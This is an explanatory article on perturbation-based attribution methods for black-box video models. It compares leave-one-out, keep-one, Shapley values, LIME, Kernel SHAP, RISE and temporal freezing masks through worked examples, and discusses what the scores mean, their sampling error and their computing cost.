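# Explaining black-box video models by altering their input: attribution to fragments and objects, and its limits

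## What does a perturbation-based explanation of a video model claim?

Perturbation-based explanation is a way to find which parts of a video affected a model's output. It involves hiding or altering one part of the video, running the model again and comparing the new output with the old one. The idea comes from work on photographs, where an early method slid a grey patch across an image and recorded the score of the predicted class at each position. It carries over to any model that accepts a video and returns an output, whatever the model's design.

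A perturbation-based explanation treats a video model as a function from a sequence of frames to an output, whose form depends on the task. An action classifier returns a probability for each of its classes, such as "basketball dunk" or "archery". A video summariser, which selects the parts of a recording worth keeping, returns an importance estimate for each frame. A question-answering model returns text. According to *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization* (2025), the first attempts to explain video summarisers looked for the parts of the video that most influenced the importance estimates.

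*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines a black box as a map from inputs to outputs. In practice, a user of a black-box model can choose the video and read the output but cannot see the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the gradients (the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes) or the activations that pass between layers. Users who see the full probabilities can detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.55, but users of a service that returns only the top label may see no change, because the label can stay the same.

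### Hiding the ball

Suppose a classifier gives a clip a probability of 0.90 for "basketball dunk". We paint the ball grey in every frame and run the model again, and the probability falls to 0.55. The ball's score is the drop in probability, 0.35. Painting over the crowd instead lowers the probability only to 0.88, so the crowd gets 0.02. An attribution is a set of such scores, one for each part of the input.

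An attribution score can also be negative, which means the region did not support the model's output. When Fong and Vedaldi altered a box around the back bumper of a truck in a photograph, the model's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, and the fill is whatever replaces a hidden part. The fill in the example is grey, but it can also be black, blur, a repeated frame or generated content. A mask is a list with a one for every part kept and a zero for every part hidden. The parts can be stretches of time or areas of the picture. Fragments and regions are parts that the method treats as single units. A fragment is a run of consecutive frames, such as a shot, and a region is a group of pixels within a frame or across several. An object track, such as the ball in the example, is the set of pixels that a segmentation model, a separate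 program for outlining objects, assigns to the same object in successive frames.

Let $x$ be the original video, $x_m$ the copy that mask $m$ produces, and $f$ the output of interest. The simplest score for part $i$ is $f(x) - f(x_m)$, where $m$ is zero only at position $i$.

### What the score asserts

The 0.35 means that replacing these pixels with grey in this clip lowered this model's probability for this class by 0.35. Changing the pixels, the replacement, the clip, the model or the class can change the number. Blurring the ball is a different experiment from greying it out, and Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation's meaning depends in large part on what it means to vary the input in the chosen way. Hiding the ball could also lower the probability of "basketball dunk" while raising that of "volleyball spiking". In another dunk clip, the same model might recognize the dunk without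 the ball, from the rim and the player's outstretched arm.

The score is therefore local. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. To show that the classifier generally relies on the ball, one has to repeat the experiment over many clips and count how often it does.

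The score describes the model rather than basketball itself. Covert and colleagues distinguish the causes of a model's output from causes in the world, which are hard to establish from observational data. For example, a dunk is defined by the ball going through the hoop, but a classifier may have learned to recognise dunks from the court and the crowd. A score near zero for the ball would then be correct.

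Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. The technique's main strength is that the editor actually changes the input and observes what follows. But this intervention also creates a problem, because the two videos differ in a single circumstance only if hiding the ball adds nothing to the video, and a grey disc flying towards the hoop is arguably a new object.

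A score also doesn't show what the model responded to in the part. The ball's score of 0.35 may come from its colour, shape or path through the air. Separating these requires further perturbations, such as one that keeps the ball visible but stops it moving. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for reducing explanation to marking important regions, and proposes explanations in terms of verbal concepts.

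### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Greying out the ball tests whether it is necessary, that is, whether the output falls without it. Greying out everything except the ball tests whether the ball is sufficient to keep the output at 0.90.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formally defines sufficiency and necessity. For a set $S$ of input features, let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and a reference distribution supplies the rest, and let $f_\emptyset(x)$ be the average output when the reference distribution supplies everything. Then $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient when $f_S(x)$ lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is $\epsilon$-necessary when hiding $S$ and keeping all the rest brings the output within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset(x)$. If hiding the ball lowers the score for "basketball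 dunk" to 0.55, but a wholly grey clip gets 0.01, the ball contributes to the score without being necessary in this strict sense. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a looser, graded measure of necessity, the share of changes to one feature alone that change the model's output.

A frame can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. For example, a clip might have two almost identical frames of the ball in the rim, and a model might output 0.90 if it receives at least one of them and 0.10 otherwise. Hiding either frame leaves the output at 0.90, so a test that hides one frame at a time scores both at zero. Keeping either frame alone also gives 0.90. Each frame is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although the pair together is necessary. The reverse happens when a model needs both the ball and the rim. Hiding either one ruins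 the prediction, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone.

Real models show the first pattern. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) reports that a single video can contain several non-overlapping sets of frames, each of which preserves the model's prediction when all other frames are masked. The size of the highlighted region also depends on whether the experiment tries to preserve the evidence for a class or destroy it. In image models, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that masks built to destroy the evidence were generally sparser, because this requires removing fewer pixels than must be kept to preserve it. A heat map is therefore ambiguous unless it is labelled with the experiment that produced it.

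### What video adds to images

Video makes all of this harder, first because it contains so many more pixels. Clips in *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), an action dataset collected from the web, measure 320 by 240 pixels and last 7.21 seconds on average at 25 frames a second. An average clip therefore has about 180 frames and 13.8 million pixels, compared with 76,800 pixels in a single frame. Models usually take fewer frames than this, but hiding pixels one at a time is still impractical.

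Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so the two-frame example above is close to typical. Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, notes that a common scoring rule gives such frames nearly equal scores, and that each score reflects only what the frame adds to the others. If an important moment spans twenty similar frames, each frame can therefore score low and seem unimportant.

Videos also contain motion, and Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) note in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that a single image may not be enough to tell dribbling a basketball from dunking one. The order of frames carries information too, and moving the same content to another point in time can change the model's decision. Most video classifiers expect a fixed number of frames, so an experimenter usually has to replace a removed frame, and the replacement may itself freeze or break the motion.

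How much motion and order matter depends on the data. Five datasets recur in this literature:

- UCF101 has 13,320 clips in 101 action classes, and a single frame is often enough to recognise the action.
- Kinetics-400 has 400 classes of human action and had 306,245 YouTube clips of about ten seconds each at its release.
- Something-Something v2 has 174 classes that name an action and leave the object open, such as "bending something until it breaks", so the evidence is more often spread over time.
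- SumMe is a collection of videos for testing summarisers.
- TVSum serves the same purpose as SumMe.

### The choices behind a score

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published explanation methods follow one procedure with three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. A summary is unavoidable because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, which gives too many results for anyone to read (Covert and Lee, 2022, *Removal-based explanations*).

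*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) extends Covert and colleagues' three choices to seven steps for video. It adds segmentation at the start and visualisation at the end, splits removal into three decisions, and leaves the other two choices unchanged.

| Step | What the designer decides | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | How to cut the video into parts | A grid of blocks in space and time; superpixels (clusters of similar, nearby pixels) that span frames; regions from the first frame that follow estimated motion |
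| Feature selection | How many parts to hide at once | One; all but one; each part with probability one half |
| Sample selection | How many altered videos to run | A fixed number; a number tied to the count of parts |
| Feature removal | Which fill to use | A fixed or average colour; blur; generated content |
| Model behaviour | Which output to track | The prediction; its error; the error over a dataset |
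| Summary technique | How to turn outputs into scores | A difference; an average; a Shapley value; a linear model |
| Visualisation | How to display the scores | A heat map; only the top parts; with or without negative scores |

The basketball example implicitly included all seven choices: an object track was hidden, on its own, in one altered video, using grey fill, and the effect was measured by the class probability, summarised as a difference and shown as a bare number. Well-known methods such as LIME and RISE combine other options for the same seven choices.

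Segmentation deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because every pixel in a region receives the same score. If a region follows an object through the whole clip, the object's first second gets the same score as its last. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also observe that when regions start from the first frame, a person who walks in later has no region of their own and ends up inside a large one meant for something else.

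A video divided into about 200 regions has roughly $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ possible masks, too many to test them all. For the methods that hide several regions at once, Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran 1,000. Scores from such a sample are estimates, and a second random sample would give somewhat different ones.

The way a heat map is displayed can also mislead. In their comparison, Gaya-Morey and colleagues dropped negative scores, since some of the methods produce none, and stretched each map's colours over the full range. Stretching the colours makes the maps easier to read, but a video in which no region mattered much can then look as vivid as one in which a single region determined the prediction.

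### Methods that look inside

Other explanation methods use the model's internals. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two families. Backpropagation methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, combine the activation maps of an intermediate layer into a heat map. These heat maps tend to be coarse, and in a network that pools information over time, adjacent frames get the same explanation. For transformers, researchers also plot the attention weights, which the network uses to weigh pieces of its input against one another.

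Access to a model's internals makes explanations faster to compute. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that Grad-CAM took under five seconds per video on two convolutional networks, whereas their perturbation methods needed from about 200 to more than 1,000 runs of the model. But Grad-CAM did not work with the architecture of TimeSformer, the transformer in their comparison, while the perturbation methods did.

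The families overlap more than their names suggest. The methods of Fong and Vedaldi and of Li and colleagues both explain a model by altering its input, but they find their masks by gradient descent, which requires the model's gradients. Commercial interfaces usually don't provide gradients, so the scores for a model behind one have to be computed from queries alone.

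## How are the outputs of many altered videos turned into scores?

Querying a black-box model on altered copies of a video produces a list of masks, each paired with the model's output. An attribution gives each part of the video one score, so every method needs a rule for turning this list into scores. The common rules can give very different scores for the same model and video because they compare different masks and weight them differently.

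Suppose a video has three fragments. A shows a dunk, B is a replay that looks almost the same, and C shows the crowd. The model gives "basketball dunk" a probability of 0.9 whenever A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Three fragments allow eight masks. Six of them leave A or B visible and yield 0.9. The other two, which show only C or nothing at all, yield 0.1.

In the formulas below, $D$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is any subset of $D$, and $u(S)$ is the model's output when the parts in $S$ are visible and the fill covers the rest.

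### Hiding one part, or keeping one part

Leave-one-out hides each part in turn, as with the basketball, and scores it by the drop in output:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Occlusion, the sliding-patch method, works the same way, except that the patch positions can overlap. When Gaya-Morey and colleagues extended the patch through time, each explanation required 1,183 altered copies of the video. They also adapted a statistical method called leave-one-covariate-out, which normally retrains a model without each feature in turn. Their version keeps the trained model and hides each region of a single video.

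Hiding either duplicate alone doesn't change the output, as with the two frames of the ball in the rim. Hiding C doesn't change it either, so all three scores are 0.

Keep-one starts from a video in which everything is hidden and reveals a single part:

$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset).$$

A alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and so does B, while C leaves it at 0.1. The scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 by which the whole video raises the output, because the duplicates A and B each get full credit for the same evidence.

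Both rules need few model runs because they test each part in only one context, but Covert and colleagues point out that they therefore neglect interactions between parts. If the model needed A and B together, the results would swap, with leave-one-out giving 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and keep-one giving three zeros. Keep-one's test videos also consist almost entirely of fill. Gaya-Morey and colleagues blame this for its poor results in their comparison, since a video with one clear region may be so unlike normal input that even a decisive region fails to raise the output.

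### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value of a part is based on the part's effect in every possible context. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint reward and must divide it fairly. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) applied it to action recognition, with frames as the players and a class's score as the reward.

Imagine revealing the parts of a hidden video one at a time, in some order, and crediting each part with the change in output at the moment it appears. The Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all $n!$ orders:

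$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}\bigl[u(P_i \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i)\bigr],$$

where $P$ runs over the orders and $P_i$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in $P$. The three fragments have six orders. A precedes B in three of them and earns 0.8 each time. In the other three B has already raised the output, so A earns nothing. A's average is 0.4, B's is the same, and C's is 0.

Many orders share the same $P_i$, so a sum over subsets gives the same value with less work:

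$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr].$$

This is equivalent to averaging the part's gains over subsets of each size, then averaging across sizes. A's gain is 0.8 when no other fragment is visible. When one other fragment is visible, A's gain is 0 if that fragment is B and 0.8 if it is C, which averages to 0.4. When both are visible, A's gain is 0. The mean of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 is again 0.4.

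The appeal of the Shapley value is that it follows from a few axioms, and no other way of dividing the output satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $u(D) - u(\emptyset)$, which is 0.8 in the example.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference in every context get equal scores, as A and B do.
- Null player: a part that never changes the output, such as C, gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores for each.

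Additivity helps explain a model's mistakes. Price and Damen subtract each frame's score for the wrongly predicted class from its score for the correct class. A negative difference indicates that the frame favoured the wrong class.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and stated the requirements in terms of models. One requirement, consistency, is that a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every context. They proved that, among methods that express the output as a sum of one effect per part, only Shapley values meet their requirements.

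The axioms determine unique scores only after someone has chosen the parts, what replaces a removed part, and which output to explain, and they don't help with those choices. Price and Damen considered replacing a removed frame with the average frame or the nearest visible one, and expected the choice to affect the scores strongly. They avoided this choice by explaining models that accept sequences of any length, so they could drop a frame without replacing it.

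### Fitting a linear formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which treats the masks and outputs as data for a regression. It fits a surrogate model, usually a linear formula with one coefficient per part, and the coefficients become the scores. For a video, the procedure is:

1. Cut the video into $n$ parts.
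2. Draw $N$ random masks and run the model on each masked copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, such as $\pi = \exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select at most $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
5. Fit the coefficients of the selected parts by weighted least squares.

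Without the limit on the number of parts, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(u(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $b_0$ is the intercept and $b_i$ is the score of part $i$.

When all eight masks in the example have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the intercept is 0.3. The coefficients match the Shapley values, but the formula fits the model badly. It predicts 0.3 for the empty video, where the model outputs 0.1, and 1.1 for the full video, which is impossible for a probability. It explains only two thirds of the variance in the outputs, because the second duplicate adds nothing once the first is visible, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a surrogate formula can fit badly, and suggested estimating how well it fits its samples and showing the user the result.

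The coefficients also depend on how the masks are weighted. If a mask's weight halves with every hidden fragment, the coefficients drop to 0.27, 0.27 and 0. If the weights fall so steeply that only the full video and the copies with one hidden fragment count, the regression reproduces leave-one-out and all three scores are zero. A user who narrows the neighbourhood to make the explanation more local can therefore reduce the scores of A and B to zero.

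The limit $K$ can leave one of the duplicates out of the explanation. With $K = 1$, either A or B appears, depending on which masks happened to be sampled, and the other fragment looks irrelevant. There is also some behaviour that no such formula can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which does not depend on which regions are present or absent.

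Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes the regression return Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the lasso step and uses

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty and the full video, so the formula must match the model exactly on both. In the example, this fixes the intercept at 0.1 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.8. The other six masks get equal weight, and the best fit is 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The error has moved from the empty and full videos to the masks in between. The formula now predicts 0.9 for the full video, but it predicts 0.5 for A alone, where the model outputs 0.9.

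LIME's scores and the Shapley values agree here only because there are just two duplicates. With a third copy of the dunk, each Shapley value would fall to 0.27, a third of 0.8, while the coefficients of the unweighted regression would fall to 0.2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two kinds of weight and finds that they divide non-linear effects among the parts quite differently.

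### Averaging the outputs of random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a rule for images that needs no regression. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) scores a part by the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(S) \mid i \in S\bigr].$$

The method draws a coarse grid of random ones and zeros, equally likely, which was 7 by 7 in the original experiments. It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with smooth transitions and shifts it by a random number of pixels. It multiplies the picture by the resulting mask, so that hidden areas fade to black. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can cause large swings in a model's output. The importance map is the sum of all the masks, each multiplied by the output it produced and scaled by how often a pixel is visible.

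In the example, every mask that keeps A or B yields 0.9, so A and B each get a raw score of 0.9. Of the four masks that keep C, three also keep A or B, so C averages 0.7. These raw scores make the irrelevant crowd look nearly as important as the dunk. Subtracting the average output over all eight masks, which is also 0.7, leaves 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

Subtracting each part's average over the masks that hide it from its average over the masks that show it gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. These are the Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but weight all subsets equally. Covert and colleagues note that RISE computes only the average over the masks that show the part. Banzhaf values satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity, but not efficiency. With the third copy of the dunk, for example, they would add up to 0.6 rather than 0.8.

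The missing baseline doesn't affect a ranking, because subtracting 0.7 from every score keeps the order the same. It does matter when readers treat the scores as amounts or compare them across videos, because a part with no effect gets a high raw score wherever the model is confident under most masks.

### Why the answers differ

| Rule | A | B | C | What the score measures | Model runs for exact scores |
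|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loss when only this part is hidden | $n+1$ |
| Keep-one | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Gain when only this part is visible | $n+1$ |
| Shapley value, Kernel SHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Average gain over all orders | $2^n$ |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Slope of the best linear formula | $2^n$ |
| RISE, raw | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Average output when the part is visible | $2^n$ |

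All five rows describe the same model correctly. An editor who wants to know whether she can cut one fragment without changing the prediction should use leave-one-out, where the zeros mean that any single cut is safe. Cutting both A and B would change the prediction, but leave-one-out doesn't test that. If she wants to know which fragment would be enough by itself, she should use keep-one. Shapley values are useful for dividing the 0.8 among the fragments, but no single experiment on the full video will show A making a difference of 0.4.

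A Shapley value also doesn't show how the parts work together. A model that needs both A and B to reach 0.9 would give them 0.4 each, the same as the model that needs only one of them. Leave-one-out and keep-one together distinguish these cases. Leave-one-out gives each part 0.8 if the model needs both and 0 if either is enough, while keep-one does the opposite. Running both takes only about $2n$ queries, so they are a useful supplement to an attribution method that needs more. Methods that search for a single good mask or a sufficient frame subset don't divide credit among the parts.

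### Sampling error and cost

Computing exact Shapley values, linear fits or RISE scores requires running the model once for every mask. The number of masks doubles with each added part, from 1,024 for 10 parts to more than a million for 20, so practical methods use only a sample of the masks.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the parts. Each order takes $n+1$ runs and gives one gain for each part. In the example, A's gain from a single order is either 0.8 or 0. After 100 orders, the typical error in A's score is 0.04, and halving that error takes 400 orders. Price and Damen reduce the computation by starting from single frames, extending the sequences one frame at a time and keeping at most a fixed number of each length, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of frames.

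Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores together from one set of masks. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) observes that most masks carry almost no weight, so the method draws masks with a probability proportional to their weight. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to drawing masks uniformly and weighting their errors. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reports much more accurate Shapley estimates from regression than from sampled orders, in tests on one decision tree with 10 features and another that used only 3 of its 100 features. Those models are small, and the result may not hold as well for a video network.

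Kernel SHAP favours masks that hide very few parts or nearly all of them. With 200 parts, about one in six sampled masks hides exactly one part or keeps exactly one. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that masks hiding more than half of the video made their Kernel SHAP scores noisier than their LIME scores.

Researchers disagree about how much the noise matters for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues call it fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An easy check is to repeat the explanation with a new random sample. If the top fragments change, the ranking was partly noise.

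RISE has another source of error, because its formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a part, not the actual number. A part that happens to be kept in 520 of 1,000 masks, instead of the expected 500, therefore scores about 4 per cent too high. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling sometimes makes their maps noisy, especially when objects vary in size. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two image classifiers.

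Gaya-Morey and colleagues used 1,000 masks for about 200 regions, or about five per region, far fewer than the 80 to 160 per cell used with the original 49-cell RISE grid. Matching that ratio on the 196-cell RISE grid they used for videos would have taken 16,000 to 32,000 runs per explanation. By default, the public LIME tool for images draws 1,000 masks, and the Kernel SHAP tool draws somewhat more than 2,048. Fewer masks may still be enough to find the most important regions, but small differences between the scores of 200 regions deserve little trust.

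Redundancy makes small samples riskier. If twenty near-identical frames show the dunk and each mask keeps a frame with probability one half, only about one mask in a million hides all twenty. A sample of 1,000 masks will almost certainly not include one. Every output is then 0.9, so LIME attributes no effect to any frame, and RISE gives the dunk and the crowd the same score apart from noise. Drawing random orders avoids this failure because every order starts with the empty video and ends with the full one, so the gains always add up to 0.8.

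Experiments on current video models take a lot of computing time even with sampling. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) estimated Shapley values for models that answer multiple-choice questions about video, treating each of up to 180 frames and each word of the text as a separate part. For each question, they sampled 5,000 coalitions, or subsets of visible parts. Their experiments on six models and 230 questions took about 7,200 hours of GPU time, an average of five hours for each model on each question, although the total includes some follow-up tests.

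To choose the sample size, Pollard and Wray compared smaller samples with one of 10,000 and found that the error had begun to level off by 5,000. They ran this check on one question with FrozenBiLM, which received ten frames. Because more parts generally require more samples, the check is only weak evidence that 5,000 would be enough for a model that receives 180 frames.

Running the model is the main concern, but producing the altered copies also takes time. In Gaya-Morey and colleagues' measurements, the model's running time grew in proportion to the number of masks, and each copy took longer to prepare when many regions were hidden at once. They don't regard speed as critical, since developers mostly use explanations while building a model rather than during live operation, and that view is reasonable for clips of a few seconds.

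The computation needed to explain a model's output can grow with the square of the video's length. Suppose a ten-second clip has 200 regions and gets 1,000 masks, or five per region. An hour of video divided equally finely has 72,000 regions and needs 360,000 runs at the same ratio. If the model processes the whole hour each time, each run also takes 360 times as long, so the explanation takes about 130,000 times as much computation as the one for the clip. If the model always samples the same few frames, the runs don't get longer, but most of the 72,000 regions are left out of its input.

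The usual solution is to make the parts larger. An hour-long recording divided into ten fragments has only 1,024 masks, about as many as Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran for a single short clip, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. However, every frame in a six-minute fragment then gets the same score.

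## Which moments did the model rely on?

A fragment several minutes long is too coarse to show whether a model recognised a dunk from the jump or from the ball dropping through the rim. To get that detail, researchers score single frames, mostly in clips from which the model receives 8 to 32 frames. Depending on the method, the result is one stretch of frames that the prediction depends on, a score for every frame, or several small sets of frames, each enough for the prediction.

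### Freezing a stretch of the clip

*Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020) adapts Fong and Vedaldi's image masks to time. The method looks for the frames whose alteration lowers the class score most, while altering as few as possible. The mask has one number $m_t$ for each frame. Unlike in the masks in the previous sections, 1 means that the frame is altered and 0 that it is unchanged.

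The main alteration is a freeze. If $x_t$ is the original frame at position $t$ and $\tilde{x}_t$ the altered one, then

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,\tilde{x}_{t-1}.$$

A frame with $m_t = 1$ becomes a copy of the frame before it, so a run of ones freezes the video. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two frames, which lets the search adjust the mask in small steps. The other alteration reverses the frames in each selected stretch, so a mask over frames 4 to 8 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on.

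To find the mask, Mänttäri and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + F_c(\tilde{x}),$$

where $F_c$ is the model's score for the class on the altered clip. The first term puts a price on every altered frame. The second, the total variation, grows whenever neighbouring values of the mask differ, so it favours unbroken stretches. The search starts with a mask in the middle of the clip and runs 300 steps of gradient descent. On Something-Something, $\lambda_1$ was 0.01, so altering one more frame is worthwhile only if it lowers the class score by about 0.01 or more.

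The method needs the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on a true black box. For short clips, a user who can only query the model could try freezing every unbroken stretch of frames instead. A 16-frame clip has 120 such stretches (the first frame can't be frozen because it has no predecessor to copy), which is fewer than the 300 steps of the gradient search. But the number of stretches grows with the square of the clip's length, reaching 300 at 25 frames, while the gradient search takes 300 steps at any length. The gradient search can also select several separate stretches at once.

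Mänttäri and colleagues used the masks to compare two kinds of network. I3D, a 3D convolutional network, treats time as a third spatial axis. Their C-LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the frames in order and passes a running summary forward. They tested both on 1,575 clips from eleven Something-Something classes, with 16 frames per clip. They also tested both on 863 clips from KTH, an older dataset of six simple actions such as boxing and running, with 32 frames per clip.

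In a Something-Something clip of two objects moving past each other, I3D's mask covered only the frames in which they first pass. Freezing those frames cut the class score from 0.999 to 0.002, while reversing them cut it to 0.414. The prediction therefore depended on the movement in those frames and, less strongly, on its direction. In a KTH clip of handclapping, freezing lowered I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversing had no effect, as expected, since clapping looks the same backwards. Greying out the frames would have removed their content, motion and order together, so it couldn't have separated these cases.

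The average mask on Something-Something was 6.2 frames long for I3D and 9.9 for the C-LSTM. On KTH the averages were 10.6 and 15.2. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that the C-LSTM passes information from the whole sequence to its final layer, so more of the clip has to change before its score drops sharply. They also note that the penalty for altering frames often stopped the C-LSTM's masks from growing before its score had fallen far. That would make its masks too short, so the penalty can't explain why they were longer than I3D's. But I3D had over nine times as many parameters and was more accurate, and either difference could affect how much of a clip a network uses.

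The comparison between freezing and reversing is weaker. On Something-Something, freezing lowered I3D's score by 0.2 more than reversing did, while the difference for the C-LSTM was 0.08. Mänttäri and colleagues take this as a sign that I3D is relatively less sensitive to reversal. However, the C-LSTM often started from a much lower score, and a score of 0.25 cannot fall by more than 0.25. They also divided the drop from freezing by the drop from reversing, and the average ratio for I3D was 8.4 with a standard deviation of 47. The average jumped to 215 when they kept clips with very small denominators, so it is a poor guide to the ratio for a typical clip.

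### A score for every frame

A temporal mask marks a stretch of video but doesn't show how much each frame in it contributed to the prediction, or whether any frame worked against the prediction. Price and Damen's *Play Fair* uses Shapley values to measure both. Computing these values requires the model's output for many incomplete versions of the video, but most video models accept only a fixed number of frames.

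Price and Damen solved this by building a model that accepts fewer. They started from the temporal relational network (TRN), which extracts features from each frame separately and then classifies the clip from the combined features. They kept the published feature extractor and trained eight small classifiers on its output, one for single frames, one for pairs, and so on up to eight frames. Let $f^s$ be the classifier for $s$ frames, and let $L$ be the length of the sequence $X$ or 8, whichever is smaller. The combined model is

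$$f^{\mathrm{ms}}(X) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\ \underset{|X'|=s}{\mathrm{mean}}\ f^s(X'),$$

where $X'$ runs over all subsequences of $X$ with $s$ frames in their original order. For a three-frame clip, this means averaging the single-frame classifier over the three frames, averaging the pair classifier over the three pairs, running the three-frame classifier once, and taking the mean of the three results. For a clip with no frames at all, Price and Damen use the frequency of each class in the training data.

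Only the small classifiers have to run again for each subsequence, so the computation is fast. On one graphics card, computing exact Shapley values took 0.08 seconds for 8 frames and 6.8 seconds for 16. Sampling reduced the time for 16 frames to 0.12 seconds. On 1,000 clips, estimates based on fewer than 19 per cent of the subsequences correlated at 0.99 with the exact values.

The drawback is that the scores describe the combined model. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha objects that attributions from such a secondary model are not attributions for the original. This objection holds for anyone who builds a second network to explain one already in use. It doesn't apply if the combined model is the one in use, or to the temporal segment network (TSN), the other network Price and Damen studied, which can already take any number of frames. A wider limitation is that the method works best on networks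 that extract features frame by frame. A 3D convolutional network mixes neighbouring frames from its first layer onwards, and a commercial interface usually doesn't return features.

Price and Damen compared their Shapley values with the scores from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For TSN, the Shapley values correlated at 0.89 with Grad-CAM and 0.85 with Integrated Gradients. For TRN, which learns relations between frames, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.60. The choice of method therefore mattered more for the network that depended more on time. In one clip of a cupboard closing, all three methods gave a high score to the first frame, where the door is open, but only the Shapley values also highlighted the frame where the door has just shut.

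### Frames that lower the score

Price and Damen then discarded frames in order of score, using eight frames from each clip in the Something-Something v2 validation set. TRN's performance fell fastest when they discarded the highest-scored frames first, and rose when they started with the lowest-scored. In the latter case, accuracy had increased by 20 per cent once four of the eight frames were gone, compared with 8 per cent using Grad-CAM's ordering and 7 per cent using Integrated Gradients'. Even with only two frames left, accuracy was no worse than at the start.

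On average, four of the eight frames lowered the score of the correct class. Price and Damen call frames with zero or negative Shapley values "distracting". They found such frames even in clips that the network classified correctly, and their share grew as the network received more frames.

A user could not obtain this gain in accuracy, because Price and Damen computed the scores for the correct class. Discarding the low-scored frames therefore gives the model information about the answer. The experiment still shows that the scores track the network's behaviour and that more frames can make a prediction worse.

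A distracting frame often supports another class. In a clip of a rolling battery, the first frames contributed more to "pulling something from left to right" than to the correct class, and the network chose the wrong label. In another clip, someone plugs a cable into a laptop and pulls it out. The frames of the cable going in supported both the correct class and the network's wrong choice, and the frame showing the cable unplugged didn't add enough support for the correct class to change the result. Across the dataset, late frames had the highest scores for "plugging something into something", because only the end of the clip shows whether the plug stays in.

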